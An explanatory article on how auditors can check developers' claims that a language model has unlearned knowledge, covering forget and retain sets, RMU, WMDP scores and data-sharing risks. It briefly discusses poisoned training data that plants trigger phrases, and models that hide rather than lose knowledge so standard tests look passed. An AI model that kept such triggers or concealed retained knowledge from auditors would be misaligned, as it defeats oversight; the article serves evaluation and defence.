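# Checking that an AI model has lost knowledge: the developer's forget sets or the auditor's own tests

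## What an auditor checks when a developer says knowledge was removed

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it when a model has learned something it should not have, such as a private person's medical history or laboratory methods that could help someone build a weapon. *Unlearning in LLMs*, a survey by Lizzo and Heck (2026), describes the obvious alternative, retraining the model from scratch without the offending texts, as computationally infeasible in most cases. The survey also distinguishes unlearning from pruning, which deletes parts of a model to make it smaller without targeting particular knowledge, and from ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), which can suppress a behavior but often damages unrelated abilities.

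When a developer says that unlearning worked, an outsider still has to find out whether the claim is true. A harmless example shows why this takes some care.

### From a sentence to a set of texts

Suppose a developer says that its model no longer knows about the Challenger disaster, the loss of a US space shuttle and its crew in January 1986. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a test for this topic from 25 facts, including that the shuttle came apart 73 seconds after liftoff. Before any unlearning, the small open model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct supplied 92 percent of these facts when asked directly.

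A removal target is a description in words of the knowledge a model is supposed to lose, such as "knowledge of the Challenger disaster." A training algorithm can't run on that phrase, so the developer has to turn it into a forget set, the texts or questions that specify what to remove. The developer usually adds a retain set, the texts or questions used to keep the model's other knowledge intact. For this target, the forget set might hold news reports of the accident or questions about it, and the retain set might hold material on earlier shuttle flights, other space missions, and topics unrelated to space.

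It is hard for a developer to choose what belongs in a forget set. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied requests to stop a model from reproducing songs and books word for word. They found text from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of one training corpus, and showed that its lyrics appear on the web in a Python file and a restaurant review. They conclude that evaluators should judge the forget set itself instead of taking it as given. Choosing a forget set for a topic like the Challenger disaster takes even more judgment because, unlike a song, a topic has no fixed text to search for.

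Unlearning can fail in two ways. Under-forgetting means that the targeted knowledge is still present, and over-forgetting means that the model has lost knowledge it was meant to keep. Peleg and colleagues give an example of over-forgetting. They asked several unlearned models which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger". The original model had correctly answered L. After training on an older dataset in which the word occurred only in the forget data, most of the unlearned models gave wrong answers or gibberish. The model unlearned with a method called RMU repeated the word "Answer".

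### Who is checking, and what counts as a check

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, describes three parties. A data owner asks for the removal, a model provider carries it out, and an auditor checks whether the model still retains the information. The auditor may be the data owner or an independent body acting on behalf of users or regulators.

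Those roles fit privacy cases best. Nobody owns the facts about Challenger or virology, so the party that wants such knowledge removed may be a regulator or the developer's own safety staff. If it is the developer's staff, the same company sets the removal target, picks the samples and reports the result, which is a good reason to want an outside auditor.

Xue and colleagues define verification as a function $V(\mathbf{w}', D_f)$, where $\mathbf{w}'$ is the unlearned model and $D_f$ is the data to forget. The function equals 1 if no influence of $D_f$ on the model is detectable, and 0 otherwise. This definition requires a specified forget set, which is no problem for a customer who wants her own records deleted, since she knows which records they are. It is harder to apply to a claim that knowledge was removed, because such a claim covers more than any list of examples and the auditor may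 never have seen the developer's list.

Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, makes the same distinction between requests with known examples and requests to unlearn a "concept" or a "fact". In the second kind, the examples only indicate what to remove. The same information appears in many other forms elsewhere in the training data, so unlearning the given examples, even exactly, would not be enough. Liu adds that what counts as an audit depends on the definition in use, and that the job is fairly easy for an auditor who only wants the model to do badly on a specified set of inputs.

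The auditor's basic tool is the probe, a question or other test item that shows whether the model still has a piece of knowledge. A held-out probe has wording or content that the developer did not use in the unlearning. An auditor-built probe is one the auditor writes without using the developer's forget or retain sets. Coverage is the share of the removal target that a set of texts or probes touches, and it matters as much for the auditor's probes as for the developer's texts.

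### How the two sets enter the training

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is a good example because its formulas are short. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, still describe it as the most common post-training baseline in studies of how well unlearning survives tampering.

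A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed about that token so far. RMU picks one layer, $\ell$, and changes the activations there. Its forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

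In this formula:

- $D_{\text{forget}}$ is the forget set, $x_f$ is one text from it, and $L_f$ is the number of tokens in that text.
- $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, in the model under training.
- $\mathbf{u}$ is a random vector of length one. The developer draws it once and then leaves it fixed.
- $c$ is a number, set by the developer, that stretches $\mathbf{u}$ to a chosen length.
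- $\|\cdot\|_2^2$ is the squared distance between the two vectors, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts in the forget set.

Training makes this loss small, which drags the activations on every forget text towards the same arbitrary point, $c\,\mathbf{u}$. Li and colleagues report that large activations of this sort in an early layer make it difficult for later layers to process them. On its own this would soon ruin the model, so there is a retain loss as well:

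$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

The symbols match: $x_r$ is a text from the retain set $D_{\text{retain}}$, and $L_r$ is its length in tokens. $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the activation for the same token, at the same layer, in an untouched copy of the original model. This loss grows whenever the model starts to process a retain text differently from before. The method minimizes a weighted sum of the two,

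$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight preservation gets against forgetting. In practice Li and colleagues update only layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it.

None of these formulas includes the removal target. If no text in the forget set mentions the rubber seal that failed on Challenger's booster, the seal contributes nothing to the loss, and the model forgets it only if the damage happens to spread beyond what the texts cover. Li and colleagues were counting on such spread. They wanted to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge "given limited samples", and they did not train on their own test questions.

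The retain set, not the forget loss, limits how far the unlearning spreads, which is why Peleg and colleagues write that the retain set "defines the effective forget set". Li and colleagues found that RMU worked better when the retain texts were quite unlike the forget texts, so they used Wikitext, a collection of general encyclopedia articles. They accept that with this choice RMU cannot determine exactly what to unlearn and what to keep, and the model lost introductory virology along with the hazardous kind. An auditor who looks only at the forget set therefore sees only part of what determines which knowledge is removed.

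### Removed, suppressed, or never learned

A model may fail to answer because the knowledge is gone, or because something keeps it from appearing in the output. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) reserve "removal" mainly for taking data out of the training set and retraining from scratch, since nobody can find and delete a single item in a model's parameters. They class most unlearning of generative models as suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. It is a little unclear whether RMU removes knowledge or suppresses it. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the unlearned model's activations and recovered the answers only slightly better than chance, but they concede that a method which alters three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason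 for suspicion. The output depends on the model's final stage, the decoder, while the knowledge left in the hidden activations depends on the rest of the network, so developers can suppress the output without removing the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a level between suppression and removal, at which knowledge is weaker but not entirely gone, and treats true forgetting as an open problem.

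Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests could suggest successful forgetting, while changed questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise. Even varied questions test only what a model can be prompted to say, so auditors can also run a relearning test, in which they train the model briefly on related material and check whether the supposedly removed knowledge returns faster than a model could learn it from scratch. Bogen and colleagues point out that even when knowledge has been removed in the strict sense, a model can produce something close to it by generalizing from its remaining training data or using facts in the prompt.

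A pretraining filter is a rule or classifier that keeps chosen documents out of the training data, so that the model never learns the knowledge and it doesn't have to be deleted later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built one for biology that could aid weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents, then searched the whole training corpus for those terms. In the full version, a second classifier decided whether to drop each document that contained at least two of the terms. A stricter version dropped all such documents, which removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training phase. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the forbidden subject, though they could still use such knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt.

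How durable a filter looks depends on the measure. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with about one billion parameters, then measured how much medical text it needed to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. It needed about 100,000 tokens, and only about 150,000 when they also applied RMU. O'Brien and colleagues used larger models and measured recovery by scoring answers to expert questions instead of text prediction, so the two results need not conflict.

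An auditor still has to ask about samples when the developer filtered the training data. The filter's key terms came from 24,453 documents that made up the WMDP forget set for biology, the same kind of material that RMU trains on. Glarou and Jaggi point out that even refined filters estimate which data teach a subject, and remain a proxy for what the model learns. For a filtered model, the auditor therefore asks for the filter's rules and the examples they were based on, instead of a forget set.

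### The developer's sets or the auditor's questions

An auditor can ask for the forget and retain sets and test the model with them. The main reason to do this is that the sets show what the developer was trying to remove and keep. For example, if the unlearned model still explains the failed seal, the auditor can check whether the forget set covers it. If the set is full of texts about the seal, the unlearning method failed, but if it never mentions the seal, the problem is the developer's choice of texts. These problems have different remedies, and the auditor can't tell them apart using outside questions alone.

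Knowing the exact data can also give the auditor something to measure against. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) studied records that had entered a model through fine-tuning. Because they knew the records, they could repeat the fine-tuning without them to get a reference model. They then ran a common test on it that compares the deleted records with supposedly unseen ones and counts a score near 0.5 as forgetting. In one setting the reference model scored 0.257, so the test would have failed a model that had never seen the records. The comparison group was probably poorly matched, since a better-matched one moved the score to 0.523. Finding this error required the list of records, so the approach does not work for an unknown pretraining corpus, which is where a model would normally have learned about Challenger.

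When a developer says that a model lacks some knowledge, an auditor has reason to test that claim with new questions. People who want the knowledge will ask for it in their own words, and the developer cannot have fitted the model to questions it has never seen. Such fitting is a real concern because, after RMU, a model that could answer almost none of Peleg and colleagues' direct questions about Challenger still revealed most of the facts once they added indirect ones, such as how many seconds into its flight the disaster of January 1986 struck. Writing new questions also means that the developer need not hand over a collection of hazardous papers, and it works on a filtered model that has no forget set to disclose.

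The drawback is that an auditor working from the one-line removal target may test the wrong facts. The auditor may not think to ask about the seal, or may ask for the year of Challenger's first flight and mark the correct answer as a failure to forget, though Peleg and colleagues class that year as knowledge to keep.

An auditor can use both the developer's forget set and their own tests, but has to write the tests before reading the forget set for them to be independent of it.

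## Stating exactly what was meant to be removed

The developer and the auditor need to agree in writing on what the model should no longer know before the auditor writes a question or asks for a file. Otherwise, when the model answers a question correctly, the developer can reply that it never intended to remove that fact, and nobody can show otherwise. An ordinary request leaves much of this unsettled. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the example of "Forget Stephen King", which could refer to the facts of his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations.

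### Four kinds of target

Sometimes a developer claims that a model now behaves like one trained without certain named documents, such as one novelist's books or one patient's records. A correct answer about a novel's plot doesn't disprove this claim, because the model could have learned the plot from reviews, and a refusal to answer doesn't prove it.

A developer can instead list the facts to be removed. Where the model learned them then doesn't matter, and the claim fails if the model reveals any listed fact, however the question is worded. Peleg and colleagues apply this rule to their 25 Challenger facts, counting a fact as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in response to any of the questions about it. Facts that follow from the listed ones are harder to handle. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the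 Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. If the written target doesn't cover such cases and an auditor asks about the Eiffel Tower, neither the developer nor the auditor can tell whether the answer counts as a failure.

Nobody can list every fact in a field such as hazardous virology, so the auditor can only test a sample. One correct answer is weak evidence that the model still has the knowledge, because a model that guesses on four-option questions gets about a quarter of them right. The developer and the auditor therefore have to agree in advance on a score above which the model fails. The written target also has to define where basic virology ends and hazardous virology begins, because there is no sharp boundary between them.

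An ability is something the model can do with tasks it has never seen, such as solving competition mathematics or finding flaws in software. A claim to have removed an ability fails if the model still does well on new tasks of that kind. Li and colleagues note that a model may know a lot about hazardous subjects but lack the reasoning to combine the steps. Conversely, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained had learned little hazardous biology but could use such information when the prompt supplied it. Anyone who names an ability as the target therefore has to specify what help the model gets during the test, such as documents or a search tool.

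How an auditor should interpret a correct answer depends on what the developer promised to remove. Suppose a developer unlearns a set of virology papers, and the model then correctly answers a question from one of them because a textbook in the training data covers the same point. If the developer promised to remove the influence of the papers, the answer is not evidence against that promise. If the promise covered a list of facts that included this point, the developer's claim is false. If it covered a whole field, the auditor counts the answer as one correct item in the model's score on that field.

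### When the claim is about documents

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for claims about documents, and would use terms such as "suppression", "editing" or "refusal training" for the rest. Most researchers use "unlearning" more broadly, but the narrow definition is still useful because it specifies what the auditor should compare the model with.

Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the documents to forget, $\Theta'$ the unlearned model, and $\Theta_R$ a model trained from scratch on everything in $D$ except $F$. Training involves random choices, so each model is one draw from a distribution of possible models, written $P(\cdot)$. Unlearning succeeds approximately if

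$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(P(\Theta'),\,P(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

where $\mathrm{Dist}$ is a chosen measure of the distance between the two distributions and $\tau$ is the tolerance. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical. The distance can compare the models' parameters or their answers to a set of prompts.

This definition covers abilities as well as recall of the documents. If training on $F$ gave the model an ability that a model trained without $F$ lacks, a properly unlearned model must lack it too. Yoon and colleagues call such an ability a derived capability. Their main case is a developer who trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions produced by another company's model, and whose model gets better at mathematics as a result. When told to remove the data, the developer could train the model to refuse the problems in that collection. The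 model would then fail every question about the disputed data but keep its improvement in mathematics. Yoon and colleagues therefore want the test to include new mathematical problems from outside the collection.

They make the same argument about poisoned data, which is examples that someone plants in a training set to make the model misbehave, for instance whenever a certain phrase appears. The auditor needs to know whether the phrase still triggers the behavior, not whether the model can repeat the planted examples. In experiments that Yoon and colleagues cite, existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behavior.

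This proposal's weakness is that it needs the comparison model, $\Theta_R$. A model that solves hard problems after unlearning may have kept the skill it got from the disputed solutions, or it may have learned the same skill from ordinary textbooks, and the auditor can't tell which without $\Theta_R$. Yoon and colleagues accept that retraining a frontier model is often infeasible, and they suggest substitutes, such as a copy of the model saved before the disputed documents entered training, or a smaller retraining study. A developer with no substitute should make a weaker claim. Anyone who promises in a written target to remove the influence of documents should therefore name the reference model as well.

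For hazardous knowledge, the retraining standard can also be too lenient. Yoon and colleagues concede that their definition lets a model keep anything it could also have learned from other documents. A regulator worried about pathogens therefore needs a target stated as facts, a field or an ability. Yoon and colleagues class the WMDP benchmark as a measure of capability suppression because its scores reflect how well a model does in a subject, not whether a defined part of the training data is gone.

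### How WMDP draws a line around a field

Li and colleagues first released WMDP with 4,157 questions and an unlearning method called CUT. A later version has 3,668 questions and came with RMU, a simplification of CUT. Anyone who cites a WMDP score should say which version it belongs to. The results below are for the version with RMU.

The WMDP benchmark sorts knowledge into three levels of hazard. Green knowledge is general science that a model should keep, such as what mitochondria do. Red knowledge is what Li and colleagues fear, such as a recipe for smallpox. They publish no questions about it because a collection of such questions would help an attacker. Yellow knowledge lies between the two and includes expert-level virology and methods for reconstructing viruses. All the WMDP questions test yellow knowledge.

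The plan is to remove yellow knowledge to reduce red knowledge, and the link between them varies by subject. In biology, research on making known pathogens more dangerous is a precursor to designing new ones. In computer security, a cyberweapon needs several components, so a model that has forgotten them is less useful for building the weapon. In chemistry, where questions on one topic vary widely in hazard, Li and colleagues collected questions near the boundary. In each case, the stated target differs from the knowledge they fear, and the link between the two is an assumption that needs its own test.

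The biology forget set includes the research papers from which experts wrote the test questions, though not the questions themselves. A fall in the test score is therefore good evidence that unlearning affected knowledge covered in those papers, but weaker evidence that it affected hazardous biology the papers leave out.

For computer security, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for phrases such as "firewall bypass", had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10, and kept those rated 9 or higher. The rating instructions come close to a written statement of what was meant to be removed. A passage counts if it has enough technical detail for a reader to carry out an attack, but not if it only discusses attacks.

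The table shows what RMU did to Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. The last five rows come from MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects. Guessing would score 25 percent in every row.

| Test | Before (%) | After RMU (%) | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | Fall |
| WMDP computer security | 44.0 | 28.2 | Fall |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 | 45.8 | None |
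| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | None |
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | None |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 | None |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | None |
| All MMLU subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | None |

The WMDP biology score fell most of the way to the level of random guessing, while the overall MMLU score lost only one point. An auditor who checked only those two scores would have missed that the virology score fell all the way to guessing. The virology score of Yi-34B, a larger model, fell even further, from 57.2 to 22.3 percent. Li and colleagues treat introductory virology as knowledge to keep, so this is over-forgetting by their own standard. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. The chemistry score did not change, which suggests that the damage stayed near the targeted subjects.

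They also tested the assumption that yellow knowledge can stand in for more hazardous knowledge. While writing the benchmark, they had removed 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information. They asked Zephyr-7B these withheld questions before and after RMU, and both times its accuracy was similar to its accuracy on the public questions. For this model and this method, the public questions were a reasonable guide to the withheld ones.

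The check can't show much more than that. With 122 questions, a score near 30 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points. The withheld questions were written in the same process as the public ones, so they may also draw on papers in the forget set, and any hazardous topic the experts overlooked would be missing from both groups. A model's score on exam questions also doesn't measure how much it would help someone in a laboratory. Outsiders can't repeat the check without the withheld questions.

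### When the list does not match what the model knows

A list of facts to remove can be wrong before unlearning starts, because it may leave out things the model knows or include things it never knew. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both errors on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because these authors don't exist, researchers can control exactly what a model learns about them.

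Kim and colleagues picked 20 authors as targets and used 15 questions about each. The model learned the answers to ten of the questions about each author. The researchers put five of those ten in the forget request and left out the other five. The model never learned the answers to the remaining five questions, which the researchers added to the request only in a second run. Their unlearning method was gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that each step makes the requested answers less likely. The table gives the probability the model assigned to correct answers at the start and after 60 steps.

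| | Known and requested | Known but left out | Other authors (to keep) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Request covers five known facts per author | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Same request plus five unknown facts per author | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

In the first run, the left-out facts became less likely only because the model was getting worse in general. The facts about other authors, which nobody wanted to remove, became less likely too, by nearly as much and at nearly the same pace. After 24 steps the two figures were 0.901 and 0.888. An auditor might mistake the drop in the left-out facts for forgetting that had spread from the requested facts.

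In the second run, the unknown facts hardly improved the forgetting of the requested ones and did a lot of harm elsewhere. The probability of correct answers about other authors ended at 0.412, compared with 0.658 in the first run. Answers about real authors also got slightly worse than in the first run. Their overlap with the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.886 to 0.776 in the first run and to 0.750 in the second.

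Kim and colleagues explain both results with gradients. The loss $L_S$ on a set of questions $S$ is high when the model finds the correct answers unlikely. Its gradient $g_S$ is the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises that loss fastest. One step of gradient ascent on a forget set $F$ moves the parameters by $\eta\, g_F$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the step is small, the loss on any set $S$ changes by about

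$$\Delta L_S \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_S\rangle$$

The inner product $\langle g_F, g_S\rangle$ is large and positive when the two gradients point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. The update therefore damages $S$ to the extent that forgetting $F$ and forgetting $S$ require the same changes to the model.

Now let $A$ be the requested facts that the model knows, $M$ the known facts missing from the request, $U$ the unknown facts, and $R$ the facts to keep. To find out whether forgetting spreads from $A$ to $M$, Kim and colleagues subtract the general damage, which they measure on $R$:

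$$\Delta L_M - \Delta L_R \approx \eta\,\big(\langle g_A, g_M\rangle - \langle g_A, g_R\rangle\big)$$

This difference stayed near zero throughout the first run, while the corresponding figure for the requested facts, $\Delta L_A - \Delta L_R$, rose sharply. Gradient ascent on one fact about an author affected other facts about that author no more than it affected facts about different authors.

In the second run, half of the forget set came from $A$ and half from $U$, so its gradient was the average of the two, and the damage to the retained facts has two parts:

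$$\Delta L_R \approx \frac{\eta}{2}\,\langle g_A, g_R\rangle + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\langle g_U, g_R\rangle$$

The second part was much larger than the first. When a fact is stored in the model, the gradient mostly affects what is specific to that fact. Otherwise there is nothing to undo, and the update makes the answer less likely by disturbing parameters that the model also uses for other things.

The formula is an approximation for a single small step, and the experiment was small, with five facts per author, so Kim and colleagues took similar measurements on three larger forget sets. They had generated these sets by prompting language models instead of using the original data. In these sets, 91, 68 and 54 percent of the material was unknown to the model, and the loss on retained facts rose by 3.53, 0.31 and 0.11 respectively. The sets differ in other ways, so the unknown material may not explain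 all of the difference in loss, but the loss rose more for sets with more unknown material, as expected from the gradient argument.

The set with the lowest share of material the model had never learned came from CONFS, a procedure that Kim and colleagues propose for cases where nobody has the training data. It asks the model what it knows about a person, splits the replies into single facts, asks follow-up questions, and discards answers the model doesn't give consistently. The share was still more than half, so asking a model is an imperfect way to find out what it knows.

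RMU's effect, by contrast, spread from specialist papers to introductory virology. The methods differ, but so do the targets, since papers in one field share vocabulary and ideas, while an invented author's birthplace has no connection with the titles of her books. A developer who promises to remove a list of facts shouldn't expect unlearning to remove anything not on the list. The developer should also test the original model on every item first and remove any that the model doesn't know.

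### A filter's rules as a target

When a developer has filtered the training data, the filter's rules take the place of a forget set. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built from the WMDP biology papers uses a list of key terms to flag documents, which can then go to a classifier for a second check. A language model extracted the terms and then checked that each was relevant to biological risk. O'Brien and colleagues then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. They trained the classifier on 198,184 labeled documents to estimate how likely a text was to contain the unwanted knowledge.

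These rules cover much more than hazardous biology. A random sample of the terms includes "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells" and "microcephaly". On a test collection that included ordinary web pages, the term list flagged 98 percent of the target documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were targets. The classifier cleared some of these false alarms, but the documents that both stages rejected still included a news item about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19.

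The classifier's cutoff also helps determine what is removed. O'Brien and colleagues rejected a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105, which removed about 5 percent of the documents in the final phase of training. For another model, they set the cutoff at 0.5 and removed about 2 percent. An auditor who receives the term list but not the cutoff can't work out what was kept out of the training data.

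The filtered models did learn less. O'Brien and colleagues removed the WMDP biology questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43 percent and the filtered models between 34 and 37. When the models had to rate each possible answer separately, without seeing the other options, the unfiltered model scored 36 percent and the filtered ones between 24 and 27, which is about chance. Scores on MMLU fell by less than two points. The question format thus affects whether the knowledge looks absent or only reduced, which is a reason to specify the format in the target as well.

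O'Brien and colleagues state that they did not try to settle where acceptable knowledge ends and used performance on WMDP biology as their target. Their evidence is somewhat circular, because the filter's terms came from the papers behind the questions used to measure its success. They also left virology out when they checked whether the models had kept harmless biology, because it overlaps too much with WMDP. Li and colleagues had used the same virology questions to show that RMU removed too much. Although both teams worked from WMDP, a model that lost introductory virology would count as damaged in Li and colleagues' evaluation but not in O'Brien and colleagues'.

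### The retain set and the edge of the target

The retain set limits how far unlearning spreads, so a fact close to the forget set and far from every retain example is unprotected. Two developers who use the same forget set but different retain sets can therefore remove different knowledge. Peleg and colleagues mean this when they say the retain set "defines" what the model forgets.

Peleg and colleagues designed their dataset, SUITE, around this. For the Challenger disaster, it has retain questions at 16 distances from the target. The nearest questions are about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. The next are about similar subjects, such as the shuttle Columbia and its loss, followed by more distant ones, such as other accidents and other space missions. Other questions resemble the forget questions only in form (how many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt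 finish the 100 meters?) or share only a word with them (how deep is the Challenger Deep?). The five most distant levels never appear in training, so they test whether protection extends to subjects that the retain set doesn't cover. Most of the unlearning methods that Peleg and colleagues tried worked better with this training data, though RMU gained little.

The RMU result is a reason to read "defines" loosely, since the method also affects where forgetting stops. The sets a developer trains on may also not match the boundary it intended. Li and colleagues collected general biology papers as a retain set but trained on encyclopedia articles instead, which mark the edge of hazardous biology much less closely. An auditor who inferred the intended boundary from those articles would wrongly conclude that Li and colleagues didn't mind losing introductory virology. The developer and the auditor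 therefore have to write the boundary down in words and then check it separately. Only a claim about named documents avoids this problem, because the retain set is then by definition all the rest of the training data.

### A sample statement

A written target for the Challenger disaster might read as follows. It borrows from the facts and questions that Peleg and colleagues wrote, and the two sides would have to negotiate the number in point 5.

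1. This is a claim about a list of facts. It makes no promise about the influence of particular documents, and a listed fact counts against it wherever the model learned that fact.
2. The model no longer reveals any of the 25 facts on the attached list, including that the shuttle came apart 73 seconds after liftoff. Before unlearning, the model revealed all 25 in at least one form of question, so the list contains nothing it did not know.
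3. A fact is still present if any question brings it out. This includes questions that never name the shuttle, and questions that give the fact and ask for the event.
4. Information that gives away a listed fact counts as that fact. The model may not supply the clock times of liftoff and breakup, for example, because the difference between them is 73 seconds.
5. The model keeps its knowledge of Challenger's earlier flights, the loss of Columbia, other space missions, the Challenger Deep, and how rubber seals work. Its average score on new questions about these subjects may fall by at most two percentage points.
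6. Neither side counts answers about the accident that fall outside the list, such as Richard Feynman's part in the investigation.
7. The auditor tests the model without a search tool and puts no documents about the accident in the prompt.

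## What to request from the developer, and the hazards of sharing it

Once the written target is settled, the auditor can ask what material the developer used to reach it. Complete copies of the forget and retain sets would be the most useful, but developers often have good reasons not to share them. The table lists the options roughly from most to least revealing.

| The developer provides | The auditor can check | The auditor can't see |
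|---|---|---|
| Full forget and retain sets | Whether any text covers a given fact, and which nearby subjects the retain set protects | Which texts the training actually used |
| A random sample of each set | What the texts are like, and roughly how common the large topics are | Most small topics |
| Document titles or hashes | Titles show subjects. Hashes show whether a document the auditor already has is in the set | What the other documents contain |
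| Topic counts | Whether a whole topic is missing | Which facts the texts cover, and whether the developer sorted them correctly |
| The filter's rules | Whether the filter would drop a document the auditor supplies | Which documents the filter dropped or missed in the real training data |
| A query service on the developer's premises | Whether the set has texts that match a phrase or question | Anything the auditor doesn't think to search for |

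### What each kind of access is worth

Even the full forget sets don't show which texts the developer used, because training may use only a small part of them. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran RMU for at most 100 steps with four texts per step. One of their forget sets had 20,000 sentences, so a run used at most 400 of them, or 2 percent. If a forget set for the Challenger disaster has one text about the failed seal and training never draws it, that text has no effect. The auditor should therefore also ask which texts were drawn, or ask for the code and random seed that reproduce the draw.

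A random sample is good for judging quality and poor for finding gaps. If a share $p$ of the texts deals with a topic, a sample of $n$ texts misses that topic with probability of about

$$(1-p)^n$$

A sample of 300 texts has a 5 percent chance of missing a topic that makes up 1 percent of the set, and a 74 percent chance of missing one that makes up 0.1 percent. In a set the size of WMDP's for biology, 0.1 percent would be about 24 papers. The auditor also has to choose the sample, for example by picking texts at random from a numbered list that the developer can no longer change.

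A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and almost any change to a file changes its hash. An auditor with a copy of a paper can therefore check whether that exact file is in the forget set, but a reformatted copy of the same paper won't match. Hashes also don't fully hide what is in the set, because anyone with a large library of published papers can hash them all and identify most of the papers in it. The same method works on short personal records such as phone numbers.

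Topic counts are most useful when they cover both the forget set and the retain set. When Li and colleagues collected a biology retain set, which they ultimately didn't use, they left out the forget papers and any paper that matched a list of hazardous topics. A harmless paper that mentions one of those topics could therefore be in neither set. Comparing the counts for the two sets would reveal gaps like this, where over-forgetting is likely.

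An auditor who has a filter's rules and cutoffs can run the filter on documents of their own choosing. If the filter lets through a paper that is clearly within the target, the auditor has found a gap without seeing any training data. Sharing the rules is also hazardous, because someone could use a classifier meant for discarding dangerous documents to find them.

With a query service, the developer keeps the data, runs the auditor's searches and returns counts or similarity scores. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement for risky biology software. Users reach the tool through the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor them and keep safeguards in place, whereas nobody can take back a full public release. In an audit, however, the developer sees every search, so auditors who search for the wording of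 their own probes reveal those probes. They should finish testing a fixed version of the model before running such searches.

None of these options proves that the developer used the data it disclosed, which is a separate problem for the testing stage. The retain set is usually easier to get than the forget set because it tends to consist of harmless text. For RMU, it was a public collection of encyclopedia articles, which a developer only needs to name.

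### Why a forget set can be dangerous to share

If the target is dangerous knowledge, sharing the forget set is hazardous because it collects that knowledge in one place. Li and colleagues kept the most hazardous knowledge out of their benchmark for this reason, and the AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* adds that someone could leak or steal such a collection. The papers in the WMDP biology forget set are all in PubMed, a public index of medical research, so someone planning to misuse them could in principle find every one. The forget set would save that person the expert work of picking out the relevant papers from among millions.

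Before publishing their benchmark, Li and colleagues dropped every question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two further experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers then reviewed the benchmark against US export controls. A developer may need the same kind of legal review before it sends a forget set to an auditor in another country.

The access terms for the WMDP biology papers are an example of controlled sharing. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that helped create the benchmark, set up an online form for requesting the papers. Applicants give their name, email address and institutions, and list every collaborator who may have access. Academic applicants also name their principal investigator. By applying, they all agree not to share the papers with anyone outside that list without explicit permission. SecureBio tells applicants to write in if the data hasn't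 arrived within 24 hours, so the checks are probably light. The Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* page has since listed a biology forget set of about 24,500 rows on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. That page gives no access terms, so an auditor should check which terms apply now.

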